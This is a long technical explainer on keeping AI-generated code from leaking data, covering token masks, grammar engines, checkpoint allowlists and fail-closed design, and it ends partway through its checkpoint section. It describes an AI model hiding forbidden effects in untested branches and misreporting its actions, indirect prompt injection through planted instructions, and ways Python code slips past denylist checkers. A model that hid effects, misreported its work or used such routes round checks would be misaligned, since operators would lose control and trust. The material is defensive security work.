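# Keeping unsafe actions out of AI-generated code with output masks, checkpoints and signed ledgers

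## How generated code becomes an action, and where it can be stopped

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write working programs from a request in plain English. At first, people mostly copied these programs into an editor, read them and ran them by hand. A coding agent combines a model with software that carries out what the model writes, so a program may run seconds after the model finishes it, on a machine that holds passwords, customer records and an open internet connection. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that agents often run code with little human oversight and often have access to an entire project directory, including secrets.

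Engineers have proposed several ways to prevent a model from writing programs that open network connections or send data out, or to prevent such programs from running. Some methods act on the model's output piece by piece as it appears. Others inspect the finished program, change the language the model writes in, or restrict the machine that runs the program. Following one program from the request to its consequences shows how these methods relate.

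### From prompt to effect

Suppose a manager has a file, `sales.csv`, with one row for each sale, and asks a model for a program that totals sales by region. The model might write this in Python:

```python
import csv

totals = {}
with open("sales.csv", newline="") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        region = row["region"]
        totals[region] = totals.get(region, 0) + float(row["amount"])
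print(totals)
```

A second version could include a few extra lines that send the file's contents to an address outside the company. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means moving data to someone who is not entitled to it. Both versions print the same totals, so a manager who looks only at the output can't tell them apart. Developers may also miss the difference. According to *SecReason* (2026), they mainly check that code works, rarely screen it for security, and tend to trust whatever runs correctly.

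The problem is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. The sales program is a borrowed program in this sense. It has to read the file to compute the totals, so denying it access would prevent the leak but also stop it from doing its job.

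A language model writes in tokens, which are fragments of text, often a short word or a few punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one and appends it to the text. The probability of a whole program Y, given a request X, is therefore a product over the steps:

p(Y | X) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X)

*Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) notes that ordinary generation only appends tokens, so each one joins a fixed prefix that conditions all later ones. If the model starts a line that opens a connection, it cannot remove that line within the same pass and will tend to write code that fits the mistake.

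The tokens form source text, which is still only a string of characters. A parser turns the string into a syntax tree, a nested structure in which `totals.get(region, 0)` becomes a call with two arguments. The tree leaves out spacing and comments, and it gives definite answers to questions such as which libraries the program imports. A runtime, in this case the Python interpreter, then executes the program. The program adds up the amounts in its own memory, but to open the file or print the result it must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system. Opening the file and printing the result are effects, which are things a program does beyond computing a value.

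Even a small program makes many of these requests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a tool that records coding agents' commands in a trial run before anyone approves them. A typical action leaves tens of kilobytes of trace, mostly from library loading and similar housekeeping. The tool removes the housekeeping and reports lasting file changes, network attempts and visible output. The two sales programs would no longer look alike in this report, because only one would show a network attempt.

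Timing matters because many effects are irreversible. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) base their argument in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* on this point. Someone can correct and rerun a program that only computes a wrong total, but nobody can recall a packet that has left the machine.

### Four points of intervention

Software can first block unsafe code while the model is writing it. At every step, the software computes a token mask, a list of the tokens the model may emit next, and gives all other tokens probability zero. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues for enforcing security at this stage, because AI tools that look for flaws afterwards miss the rare ones that matter most. Once the program is complete, software can apply a checkpoint, a deterministic test that the program must pass before anyone accepts or runs it. The case for checkpoints rests on the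 maxim of distrusting the producer and checking the evidence, which *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) traces to the "proof-carrying code" of the 1990s.

A designer can also choose the language that agents write in. Odersky and colleagues propose one whose compiler tracks capabilities, which are unforgeable values that a program must hold to perform a given effect. Finally, the operating system can limit the program while it runs. NVIDIA recommends this in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* because such limits cover every process, however it started.

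These points differ in how much can be examined. While the code is being written, only the beginning of the program exists. Livshits concedes that it is too early to call a partial program insecure because it has not yet cleaned up untrusted input, since it may still do so further down. At a checkpoint, the whole text can be examined, but not the values that will arise when the program runs. For example, an address that the program reads from a settings file appears nowhere in its source. At run time the actual address is available, but by then the program is about to act on it.

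The choice of language is harder to place on this line, because it is made before the first token is generated but enforced at later stages. The system that Odersky and colleagues built combines a language, a checkpoint and a run-time limit. The agent submits a snippet of Scala code, a compiler checks it, and the code can reach files, processes and the network only through a single library.

*SecReason* also lists measures that act before any code exists, such as training a model on secure examples or adding security advice to the prompt. These may well make the unsafe sales program less likely, but they cannot establish whether the delivered program is safe, and they do not block any code.

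### Failing closed and failing open

A check can crash, time out or fail to reach a decision. A fail-closed system then releases nothing, just as when the check rejects a program, while a fail-open system lets the program through. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open as falling back, after an error, to a state less secure than the other options. One example is a network switch that starts broadcasting traffic to every connected machine, including an eavesdropper's, when its address table fills up.

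Suppose the checker crashes on the sales program because the program uses Python syntax newer than the checker's parser. A fail-closed system does not run the program, while a fail-open system catches the error, perhaps logs it, and runs the program anyway. Programmers can build a fail-open system by accident. If the list of problems starts out empty and the checker crashes before adding anything, the list looks just like a clean result.

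A time-out poses the same problem less obviously. A checker with a five-second limit may run out of time on a tangled program without approving or rejecting it. If a time-out counts as a pass, anyone who can influence the program has a reason to make it slow to analyse.

A model may reach its token limit in the middle of a program. Constrained decoding, which generates text under a token mask, does not prevent this. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes the usual rule, which keeps a token if the resulting prefix can still be completed into a valid program. The rule does not ensure that the model completes the program before the limit, and an unfinished Python program often still runs. If the first half copies customer records into a report and the second half would have removed the names, the fragment produces a report with the names in it. A fail-closed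 system therefore rejects output that reaches the limit, even if the fragment parses.

MITRE attributes fail-open designs to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. The wish is reasonable, because under a fail-closed rule a broken checker halts all work, and an attacker who can crash the checker can halt work on purpose. Hu and colleagues explicitly accept this tradeoff. Their proposed guarantee covers what generated code does to the outside world, but not whether the code does anything useful. Failing closed seems right for the sales file, because late totals are a nuisance, while a leak can't be undone.

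### Allowlists and denylists

Designing a check means deciding whether it fails closed when it returns no result, and how it handles actions its author didn't anticipate. An allowlist permits only the actions on it, while a denylist blocks only the actions on it. For the sales program, an allowlist might contain the `csv` library, read access to one file, and printing. A denylist might contain every networking library its author could think of. Either would stop a crude version of the leak.

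An allowlist and a denylist fail differently when the author forgets something. If the allowlist omits a harmless library for exact decimal arithmetic, a legitimate program fails and somebody complains the same day. If the denylist omits a networking library, everything appears to work. Saltzer and Schroeder made this argument in 1975 under the name "fail-safe defaults", one of their eight design principles for protection, and credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. They reasoned that designers of a large system will consider some objects inadequately, so the default should be no access. Mistakes in a mechanism that grants permission tend to refuse too much, which people notice, while mistakes in one that excludes tend to allow too much, which may go unnoticed in normal use. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example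 of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can never use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

Denylists are still common. MITRE notes that they often cover only the best-known bad inputs. CIRCL's *CWE-184* page, which collects reports of incomplete denylists, lists 372 vulnerabilities. In one from August 2026, the command-line version of the coding tool Continue had only an incomplete denylist to block destructive shell commands when it ran unattended.

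However, an allowlist is only as safe as the items on it. NVIDIA warns that attackers often get around one by using an approved tool to call a restricted tool. Odersky and colleagues object that lists of permitted commands and paths are applied to one step at a time, so an agent may read a secret in one permitted step and send it away in another. Practitioners sometimes combine allowlists and denylists. NVIDIA advises using denylists that no user can override for the most sensitive files, and refusing by default anything the other rules don't cover.

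### What "unrepresentable" means

Default refusal can go further than a list by limiting the language the model writes in. Suppose the company gives the model a small reporting language with four operations: read the rows of the file in question, group them by a column, sum a column, and print the result on the manager's screen. The model can still write a bad program, such as one that totals the wrong column, but it cannot write one that sends the file to an outside address, because no combination of the four operations does that. The action is unrepresentable, meaning that no program in the permitted language performs it, so no check is needed to recognise programs that leak the file.

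Louf's *The control layer for AI* distinguishes between "will not" and "cannot". Testing each output and asking for another when the test fails makes an unsafe action less likely ("will not"), while removing the action from the set of valid outputs makes it impossible ("cannot"). In one of his examples, the delete commands are removed from a database query language, so the model cannot write them. Louf's company, .txt, sells software of this kind, and his post argues for using this approach with agents but does not test it.

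The argument is sound for the language itself, but it holds in practice only if each operation does no more than its description says. If `print` also writes to a log that another service publishes, the code can leak the sales file through `print`. Permitted operations can also combine to produce an unwanted result. Another of Louf's examples limits each refund to between 0 and 500 dollars, which on its own does not prevent two refunds of 400 dollars. Louf allows for rules that depend on earlier steps, and he acknowledges that the question is then whether the designers specified the allowed behaviour correctly. The argument does not extend to full Python with a few forbidden words, because Python offers many ways to achieve the same effect, and the forbidden action can usually still be written in another form.

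### Three sources of unsafe code

How many of these safeguards are needed depends on why a model might write an unsafe program. The most ordinary reason is a mistake. A model asked for sales totals might upload the figures to an online charting service because many published examples do so. Livshits cites a study by Yan and colleagues in which models produced vulnerable code at rates between 9.8% and 42.1%. Reasoning about security does not reliably prevent such mistakes. *SecReason* found that among runs in which a model's written reasoning mentioned security terms, between 5.4% and 61.1% still produced insecure code. These figures count many kinds of flaws, such as missing checks on input, so they are evidence of mistakes in general rather than an estimate of how often a program would leak a file.

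Unsafe code may also come from instructions that someone has planted in material the model reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. NVIDIA's security team considers it the primary threat to coding agents and says the instructions can be planted in places such as code repositories, proposed changes and project instruction files. In the sales example, they could be in a spreadsheet cell if the agent shows the model a few rows so that it can learn the column names. An attacker who can prompt the model directly doesn't need to plant anything. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, records a case much like the sales example, in which a component of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, ran model-written Python without proper sandboxing to answer questions about CSV files. Anyone who could send it prompts might have got the model to write a script that ran commands on the server.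 The developers fixed the flaw, which the record classifies as an incomplete denylist, in version 3.1.0.

Finally, the model itself may seek the unsafe effect. Hu and colleagues treat the generator as "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way. It may hide a forbidden effect behind a branch that no test runs, and it may misreport what it has done. They mention a compromised provider and poisoned training data as possible causes. Odersky and colleagues likewise allow for a model that cooperates fully with an attacker. This is an assumption to design against, not an estimate of how often models behave this way.

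A defence can do well against one of these sources and poorly against another. Honest errors tend to involve common libraries, so a denylist of the ten most popular networking libraries might catch nearly all of them. But someone who plants instructions, or a hostile model, can study the list and look for a library that isn't on it. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction, arguing that a mechanism that prevents mistakes has little value as protection if people can deliberately bypass it.

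Sources disagree about where to intervene partly because they address different threats. Livshits sets aside prompt injection and malicious models to concentrate on ordinary vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's guidance makes inaccurate output the user's responsibility and focuses its controls on planted instructions. Hu and colleagues assume a worst-case generator from the start.

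## Blocking unsafe code while the model writes it

The software removes forbidden tokens before it picks one, so a token mask works the same way whether the model is about to make a mistake, follow a planted instruction or pursue a hostile aim. Checks on finished code depend on someone finding the flaw, but supporters of constrained decoding argue that a mask does not.

### The case for acting during generation

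Livshits explains why tools that look for flaws after code is written miss the rare ones. A large program has far more possible paths than anyone can test, and exploitable flaws tend to lie on unusual paths, such as error handling or two operations that collide only under heavy load. When a tool that attacks the program finds nothing, it may not have reached the flaw. A real attacker can spend longer, use a stronger model or concentrate on one target, and next year's models may find flaws that today's miss.

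Formal verification could give firmer answers, but Livshits doubts that it suits people who let an assistant write most of their code. He cites Astrogator, a system that compares a program with a formal statement of what the user wants. In a test on 1,260 programs, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. A person has to judge the remaining cases, and developers who accept every change by default do this poorly. He therefore wants hard constraints on what a model can produce, rather than methods that only make unsafe code less likely.

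Livshits mostly wants to force protective code in, such as array bounds checks, while Louf wants to keep dangerous operations out. Under Louf's proposal, an agent that writes TypeScript could use `fetch` to contact approved addresses but could not use `child_process`, the library that starts other programs. The permitted language would also change as the agent worked. Suppose an agent reads a public bug report containing hidden instructions to copy files from a private repository. Louf argues that the attack fails even if nobody detects it, because the agent has no operation for opening that repository and no valid reference to it. A security team can also review the written definition of the permitted language once and compare it between versions.

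Unlike training and prompting, a mask does not have to overcome the model's tendencies. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a frontier model for code in TileLang, a language for programming graphics processors. Without a mask, the model used a spelling from a neighbouring language in every sample. Removing that spelling from the permitted tokens takes the same effort no matter how likely the model is to produce it.

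Livshits, like Louf, does not test this approach. Their argument holds only if software can apply the rule to unfinished text and computes the mask correctly.

### From grammar to mask

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings belong to a language. The small reporting language for the sales file needs only a few:

```
program   ::= statement+
statement ::= call " as " NAME "\n"
            | "print(" NAME ")\n"
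call      ::= "total(" NAME ", " COLUMN ", " COLUMN ")"
            | "sum(" NAME ", " COLUMN ")"
COLUMN    ::= "region" | "amount"
NAME      ::= [a-z]+
```

A vertical bar separates alternatives, a plus sign means "one or more", and `\n` is a line break. In this version, `sales` already stands for the rows of the file. `total` adds up one column for each value of another, `sum` adds up a whole column, and `as` gives the result a name. The manager's program is then two lines long:

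```
total(sales, region, amount) as result
print(result)
```

No rule produces an import statement, and the only words that can precede an opening bracket are `total`, `sum` and `print`.

While the model writes, a parser tracks the text's position in these rules, called the parser state. After `total(sales, ` the rules require a column, and after `as ` they require a name. The engine, the software that computes the mask, uses the parser state to work out which tokens may come next.

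Let L be the set of complete programs that the grammar allows. A piece of text w is a viable prefix if some continuation turns it into a program in L. Arjmandi (2026), in *GRID*, describes an engine for database queries in the language SQL. In slightly simplified notation, his definition of the mask after text w is:

M(w) = { t : w followed by t is a viable prefix }, plus the end-of-text token if w is already in L

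The definition has to use prefixes. If the engine admitted only tokens that completed a program, it would reject `total` and every other first token, and generation could never start.

The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit. XGrammar's *Constrained Decoding*, the documentation of a widely used engine, explains that the engine sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. The remaining probabilities then grow in proportion until they add up to one. Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2026), in *SEM-CTRL*, give a formula for this constrained distribution, which can be written as:

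q(t | w) = p(t | w) / Σ p(u | w), summing over all u in M(w), if t is in M(w)

q(t | w) = 0 otherwise

Suppose that at the start of the program the model gives `import` a probability of 0.50, `total` 0.30, `sum` 0.15 and `open` 0.05. No program in the reporting language begins with `import` or `open`, so the engine masks both. The other two hold 0.45 between them:

- `total`: 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67
- `sum`: 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33

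`total` is still twice as likely as `sum`, and the model's first choice has been excluded. The software picks one of the two, the parser advances, and the engine computes a new mask. Over a whole program, these adjustments can distort what the model writes, but the software still can't pick an excluded token.

Whether the mask allows a token depends on the token's position. The model may write `import` after `as `, because there the word only labels a result and is never executed. A ban on the `import` token would block this harmless use, and it would miss the same word spelled with the two tokens `im` and `port`. At the start of a statement, the grammar also excludes `im` and even a lone `i`, because no statement begins with that letter.

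The engine has to exclude forbidden tokens completely. If it only lowers a token's score, the token keeps some probability, and Arjmandi notes that this voids the guarantee.

Software can also get the same result without computing the whole mask. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, let the model propose a token and then test whether the text can still become a valid program. If it can't, the software sets that token's probability to zero and draws again. This usually takes only a few attempts, and none requires running the model again.

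### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

The symbols of a grammar, such as `print(` or a column name, rarely match the model's tokens. A token may be a fragment of a symbol, or it may contain the end of one symbol and the start of the next. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the main source of complexity in building these engines.

An engine can't discard every token that is only part of a name, because a model needs such tokens to spell most names. In one of Arjmandi's examples, a query is allowed to use a table called `employees`, and the model has written `emplo`. The token `yees` completes the name, so the engine admits it. The token `yer` would produce `employer`, which doesn't start any permitted table name, so the engine blocks it.

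Tokens that cross a boundary are harder to check. Suppose one token consists of a closing bracket and a line break. It correctly ends the statement after `print(result`, but it is an error after `sum(sales, amount`, where ` as ` has to follow the bracket. An engine that checked only the bracket would admit the token in both places and allow invalid code. The engine has to check the full parser state, including which rule the text is partway through.

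A vocabulary can hold 150,000 tokens, so testing each one from scratch at every step would be slow. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) explains that XGrammar separates tokens it can judge without context from those that need it. Arjmandi's engine makes a similar split, saving the results for the first group and checking the second against the current state at every step. It also groups tokens that must get the same result, which cut the checks per step from about 25,000 to about 150 in his SQL tests. According to *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), other engines, including llguidance and Formatron, derive the valid tokens from a parser state that they update as the text grows.

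Enforcing a fixed grammar now usually adds little delay. Arjmandi, who works for the company behind GRID, reports a median of 3.6 to 6.7 microseconds per mask, depending on the vocabulary. However, the slowest 1% of steps took more than 5 milliseconds, and llguidance's speed was steadier. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report almost no added delay when their engine runs inside a modern serving system. Rules stricter than a fixed grammar can express tend to take longer to enforce.

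### What a name refers to

The reporting grammar accepts this program, although nothing defines `profit`:

```
print(profit)
```

The rule for `print` accepts any name and cannot require an earlier `as profit`. Adding rules of the same type would not solve the problem in general, because the grammar is context-free, meaning that each rule applies to its symbol regardless of the surrounding text. A parser for such a language can use a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. This suits nested brackets, where the last one to open is the first to close, but is badly suited to checking that two names match, because the stack returns the letters of the first name in reverse.

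Zhang and colleagues show that no context-free grammar can enforce definition before use for arbitrary names. If one could, another could describe exactly the strings of the form w#w, in which the same arbitrary word appears on both sides of a marker, and mathematicians have proved that no context-free grammar can do that.

In the reporting language, an undefined name causes a harmless error. Python is riskier because a program can give a function a second name and call it by that name, so a grammar that limits the words before an opening bracket doesn't limit which functions run. The reporting language avoids this problem because its grammar fixes the callable words and no statement can change what they do.

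Zhang and colleagues address this by changing the grammar during generation. Their system records each name as the model defines it. Wherever the code has to refer to an existing name, the system replaces the open rule for names with a list of those that exist. After the first line of the sales program, for example, `print(` could be followed only by `sales` or `result`. They demonstrated this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, writing TileLang. At one such point, the open rule allowed 32,451 tokens, and the model used a name that didn't exist. With the list in place, the share of output in which every name was valid rose from 0% to 100%. The system processed 10.6% to 17.8% less text in the same time than XGrammar alone.

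A mask can block more errors if it also checks types. A type records what kind of value an expression has, such as a number or a string of text. Mündler and colleagues give the example of a TypeScript program that has reached `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires a string. The grammar permits `, 10)` next, and CodeLlama 34B chose it, so the program didn't compile. Their engine searches for operations that turn a number into a string, finds `.toString()`, and blocks continuations that cannot lead to the right type. An ordinary type checker can't do this because it works on complete programs, so they built a parser that tracks names and types in unfinished ones.

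The type mask matters for reliability because types caused 94% of compilation errors in the tests, while syntax caused only 6%. The mask cut compilation errors by more than half when models of 2 to 34 billion parameters wrote new programs or translated existing ones. The number of programs that worked correctly rose by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms.

The gain for security is narrower and comes from refusing undeclared names. If the environment declares no networking function and offers no indirect way to reach one, the model cannot refer to one. Correct types do not rule out a leak, because a TypeScript function that sends a string to another machine can have the same type as one that prints it. Types would help more in a language where they record effects.

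Albinhassan and colleagues attach logical conditions to grammar rules so that a mask can account for earlier steps. They tested this on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a robot arm rearranges blocks and can't pick one up while holding another. On 50 problems, 40% of the plans from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model obeyed the rules, both without a mask and with an ordinary grammar. With the logical conditions, every plan obeyed the rules, but only 40% solved the puzzle, up from 30%, because a plan can keep lifting and replacing the same block without breaking a rule. Adding a search for good plans raised the share that solved the puzzle to 98%.

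A comparable condition for the sales program would forbid any function that sends data once the program has read customer rows. This resembles Louf's idea of a language that changes as the agent works. However, Albinhassan and colleagues tested puzzles, planning and data formatting, which are much more regular than general code. Checking their conditions can also take exponential time in the worst case.

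### Which rules a mask can enforce

A left-to-right mask can enforce a rule if every violation shows in a finite prefix that no continuation could bring back within the rule. The engine blocks the token that would complete such a prefix. This includes the end-of-text token, so an engine can enforce "close every file" by blocking that token until the program has closed them all. The engine must also be able to detect the violation from the text, which becomes difficult when a rule concerns what the program does when it runs.

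| Rule | Where a violation shows | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Import nothing | First letters of the statement | A fixed grammar |
| Use only defined names | The undefined name | A grammar that the engine updates with each definition |
| In a program without loops or functions, send nothing after reading customer rows | The call that sends data | A mask that takes account of earlier calls |
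| In a program without loops or functions, close every file | The end-of-text token | A mask that withholds this token |
| Contact only company addresses, when a settings file supplies the address | Nowhere in the program's text | A limit at run time |

The third and fourth rules need their qualification because code doesn't always run in the order it is written. In a loop, a program could send data in line 3, read customer rows in line 4, and send those rows when line 3 runs again. Blocksworld plans avoid this problem because they have no loops. In general code, the mask would have to forbid reading and sending in the same program, which is safer but also blocks some harmless programs.

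Even in SQL, the order of the text can make a rule hard to enforce while the model writes. Arjmandi considers a rule that hides particular columns of particular tables. An SQL query lists its columns before its tables, and it may refer to a table by a short name that it introduces only later. When the model writes a column, the engine can't yet determine which table it belongs to. Arjmandi concludes that no left-to-right context-free mask can enforce such a rule, and his system checks it on the finished query instead.

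Livshits prefers diffusion models because of the limits of left-to-right generation. These models produce the parts of a program together instead of one token after another. He suggests constraining whole functions or loops while the model is still generating. In support, he observes that most security fixes change only one or two lines within a single function, which suggests that local constraints could prevent many ordinary flaws. Such constraints would help less against a leak that reads a file in one function and sends its contents in another.

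### Evidence on flaws, commands and queries

Researchers have tested masks and related methods on code, but mostly to reduce flaws or errors. An early example, *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), introduced a benchmark called CodeGuard+. Its 91 programming prompts cover 34 classes of weakness in C, C++ and Python, and it includes tests to check whether each program works. For each prompt, the researchers specified phrases the code had to contain, such as the name of a safe function, or had to avoid. The software developed several partial programs in parallel, steering some towards the required phrases. Two analysis tools then looked for vulnerabilities, and a program counted as secure only if neither found any.

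The main measure was the share of programs that were both correct and secure. Adding constraints to the same sampling method raised this share from 33.8% to 51.3% for CodeGen-2.7B and from 49.0% to 60.9% for CodeLlama-34B. GPT-4 scored 47.5% without constraints. The gain in security came with some loss of working code, as the share of CodeLlama programs that passed the functional tests fell from 81.7% to 69.8%.

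These odds are better, but they fall well short of the guarantee in Louf's "cannot". The method didn't always satisfy its own constraints, so Fu and colleagues generated up to 100 programs per prompt to collect ten that did. Even then, about 37% of CodeLlama's correct programs failed the security check. A program can include a required phrase without being any safer, as when it checks a pointer after using it.

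Fu and colleagues also tried a method that adjusts all the tokens of a program together, for much the same reason that Livshits favours diffusion. With StarCoder2-3B, 46.1% of the programs worked, against 77.6% with ordinary sampling. The method had trouble with long phrases and confused similar punctuation marks. Access to the whole program was not enough to make constraints work well, though the result doesn't refute Livshits, because the method was not a diffusion model.

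NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes a more recent test of 13 small models on 299 tasks in Bash, the command language of many Linux systems. Joseph Lucas, of the company's AI Red Team, built a tool that turns the help text of commands into grammars. Grammar-constrained decoding raised the average pass rate from 62.5% to 75.2%. Across all 3,887 pairs of model and task, it fixed 676 failures but caused 181 new ones on tasks that the models had previously completed.

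This improvement can't be credited to the grammar alone, because when a constrained command still contained a syntax error, the software returned the error to the model and let it try again without the grammar. The benefit also varied by task, reaching 17.4 percentage points on commands that filter or transform text, while the average fell by 0.4 points on loops and other complex constructions.

The weakest models gained the most, with Qwen3-0.6B rising from 16.7% to 59.2% while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained only one point. Arjmandi found a similar pattern in SQL, where a mask added 13 points of accuracy for a model with half a billion parameters and about one point for a model with 7 billion. Masks therefore seem to help reliability less as models improve, but there is still a security reason to use them, because a capable model can still follow a planted instruction.

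Neither CodeGuard+ nor the Bash study tests that security argument directly. Fu and colleagues counted vulnerabilities, and NVIDIA counted completed tasks. Neither reports how often a model under a mask still produced a file, process or network operation that the mask was meant to exclude. The Bash study's grammar for `openssl` includes an option that connects to another machine. That is reasonable in a test of reliability, and NVIDIA says the grammars are not meant to prove that accepted commands are safe. NVIDIA suggests designers could add rules, such as requiring time limits or allowing only encrypted connections.

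Arjmandi's work on SQL comes closer to a test of excluded effects. For a user who may only read data, his system deletes the grammar rules for inserting, updating and deleting records. He describes a test without a language model, in which a program visits every reachable position where a name can appear and tries every available combination of tokens that could spell a forbidden name. This suits the claim better than counting a cooperative model's mistakes, because the mask is supposed to work whichever tokens the model ranks highest. But the test covers only one company's engine and a language far smaller than Python, and it doesn't check for effects hidden inside a permitted database operation.

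He also describes how an earlier version of the engine could fail without any visible sign. It reused saved masks across databases, and a randomised test found that words from one database's permitted list could enter the mask for another. A later syntax check would not catch this error, because a forbidden table name is still grammatical. The engine therefore belongs to the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

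### When the engine cannot supply a mask

Sometimes an engine finds no permitted token. Every probability in the formula is then zero, so renormalising would mean dividing by zero. Arjmandi proves that this cannot happen under certain conditions, but it did happen within 100 generations when his system was run on a real database. One column was called `Official_ratings_(millions)`, and the grammar didn't allow brackets in column names, so the model couldn't finish the name once it had started. The system now checks names in advance and raises an error if a mask is empty. This is fail-closed as long as the surrounding software discards the unfinished text.

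Zhang and colleagues instead switch to a looser grammar when no defined name fits, so that generation can continue. They acknowledge that their system gives up its guarantee at that point. This makes sense for reducing invented names, but a security rule that is dropped when it can't be satisfied fails open. The second attempt in the Bash study has the same weakness. It recovers some failed tasks but would also remove any security policy in the grammar.

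A mask can also arrive late when a busy server is handling many requests. Arjmandi's system makes the delayed request wait for a later round while the others continue, rather than using a rough mask that admits slightly too many tokens. One wrongly admitted token is enough to take the output outside the permitted language.

Truncation can defeat even a correct mask, as in the earlier example of the unfinished customer report. Arjmandi's engine can reserve enough tokens to write the shortest valid ending, but only if it controls the generation loop. If it only filters scores for other software, the output can still be truncated. The shortest ending may also omit an important step, such as removing customers' names, so for a security rule it is safer to reject any program completed this way.

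Agents that mix explanations with code create another gap. Li and colleagues' engine can switch grammars when a particular tag appears in the output. Text outside the tagged part may be unrestricted, so the software that runs the code has to accept code only from the part the strict grammar covers.

Customers who use a model over the internet cannot apply a mask themselves, because a mask has to act after the model computes its scores and before the software picks a token, and both steps happen on the provider's machines. They can use a custom grammar only if the provider accepts one, and only in the formats and sizes its engine supports. They also have to trust the provider to handle errors and late masks safely. Fu and colleagues applied their constraints only to open models and ran GPT-4 without them.

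If a provider accepts only a schema for JSON, a common data format, the schema has to restrict the program itself. A schema with one text field called `code` guarantees valid JSON but allows any program inside that field. A designer can instead represent each step of the reporting language as a JSON object whose operation field accepts only `total`, `sum` or `print`. The customer's own software then carries out those steps and never runs text from the model as code. This blocks all other operations without a custom grammar, but it suits small languages much better than general programming.

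## Checking the finished program before it runs

A customer who cannot apply a mask on a provider's machines can still inspect the program that comes back. A checkpoint needs only the program's text, so it works on code from a rented model, an open model or a human programmer, and the customer can keep using it after changing suppliers.

A checkpoint also has access to the whole program. No left-to-right mask can enforce the SQL rule, but a checkpoint can enforce it with a simple lookup, because the complete query includes the names of its tables. The checker is ordinary software, separate from the model and from the servers that run the model. An auditor can test it on thousands of programs without using a model, and can repeat an old decision by running the same checker on the same text.

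An allowlist check examines every branch of the program, including branches that no test would run, and rejects anything not on the list. A hostile model therefore gains nothing by hiding a forbidden call in an error handler. Livshits objects to checking afterwards because tools miss rare flaws on unusual paths, but that objection applies to tools that search for flaws, not to an allowlist check.

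### A syntax-tree allowlist

A simple checkpoint for the sales program takes about twenty lines of Python. It parses the text into a syntax tree, visits every node and compares what it finds with three lists:

```python
import ast

NODES = {"Module", "Import", "alias", "Assign", "Expr", "With",
         "withitem", "For", "Call", "keyword", "Attribute", "Subscript",
         "BinOp", "Add", "Dict", "Name", "Load", "Store", "Constant"}
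IMPORTS = {"csv"}
CALLS = {"open", "csv.DictReader", "totals.get", "float", "print"}

def accept(source):
    try:
        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
            if type(node).__name__ not in NODES:
                return False
            if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
                if any(item.name not in IMPORTS for item in node.names):
                    return False
            if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
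                if ast.unparse(node.func) not in CALLS:
                    return False
        return True
    except Exception:
        return False
```

`NODES` holds the permitted kinds of syntax, `IMPORTS` the permitted libraries and `CALLS` the permitted function calls. The non-leaking version of the sales program uses only these, so the function returns `True`. Suppose the leaking version adds a line that imports `urllib.request`, Python's standard library for web requests, and another that uses it to send the rows away.

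| Part of the program | Kind of node | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `import csv` | Import | Permitted library |
| `open("sales.csv", newline="")` | Call | Permitted call |
| `float(row["amount"])` | Call | Permitted call |
| `import urllib.request` | Import | Refused, library not listed |
| `urllib.request.urlopen(...)` | Call | Refused, call not listed |

In practice the checker stops at the import. It would refuse the call as well if the program somehow had the library already.

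The checker also refuses a program if an error occurs during the check, because the last two lines turn an exception into `False`. A very deeply nested program can crash the whole Python process, which no `except` clause can catch, so the software that calls the checker has to treat no result as a refusal.

This version is still too weak for real use. It permits `open` without checking which file the program opens or whether it opens the file for writing. It also identifies functions by name, and a Python program can assign a different function to a permitted name. A usable checker would allow `open` only with fixed arguments, refuse any assignment to a listed name, and list the attributes a program may read from an object.

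RestrictedPython, a tool for running untrusted Python inside a larger application, applies the same idea more thoroughly. According to its *API overview*, the tool has a separate rule for each permitted kind of node and refuses any node without one. When a new version of Python adds a feature, the tool blocks it until someone writes a rule. Groovy's *SecureASTCustomizer*, a comparable component, guards against future features in a similar way. RestrictedPython also compiles the program itself, so the application can run exactly the code that passed the check. A company that checks a file and later runs it from disk must make sure nobody changes the file in between.

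RestrictedPython's developers state that it is not a sandbox or a secured environment. According to its design notes, this is because a program compiled under restrictions can still call libraries, so the host application also has to limit which libraries and functions the program receives.

### Forbidden functions without forbidden names

In a language like Python, a denylist could name every networking library and still miss the leak.

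Python treats functions and libraries as values that a program can store, pass around and look up while it runs. This lets a program call a function whose name never appears in its source. The program can work out the name from data, reach the function through another object that holds a reference to it, or build new source text and execute that. A checker that compares the names in the syntax tree with a denylist finds no match in any of these cases. An allowlist therefore has to exclude these mechanisms entirely, even in programs that would use them safely.

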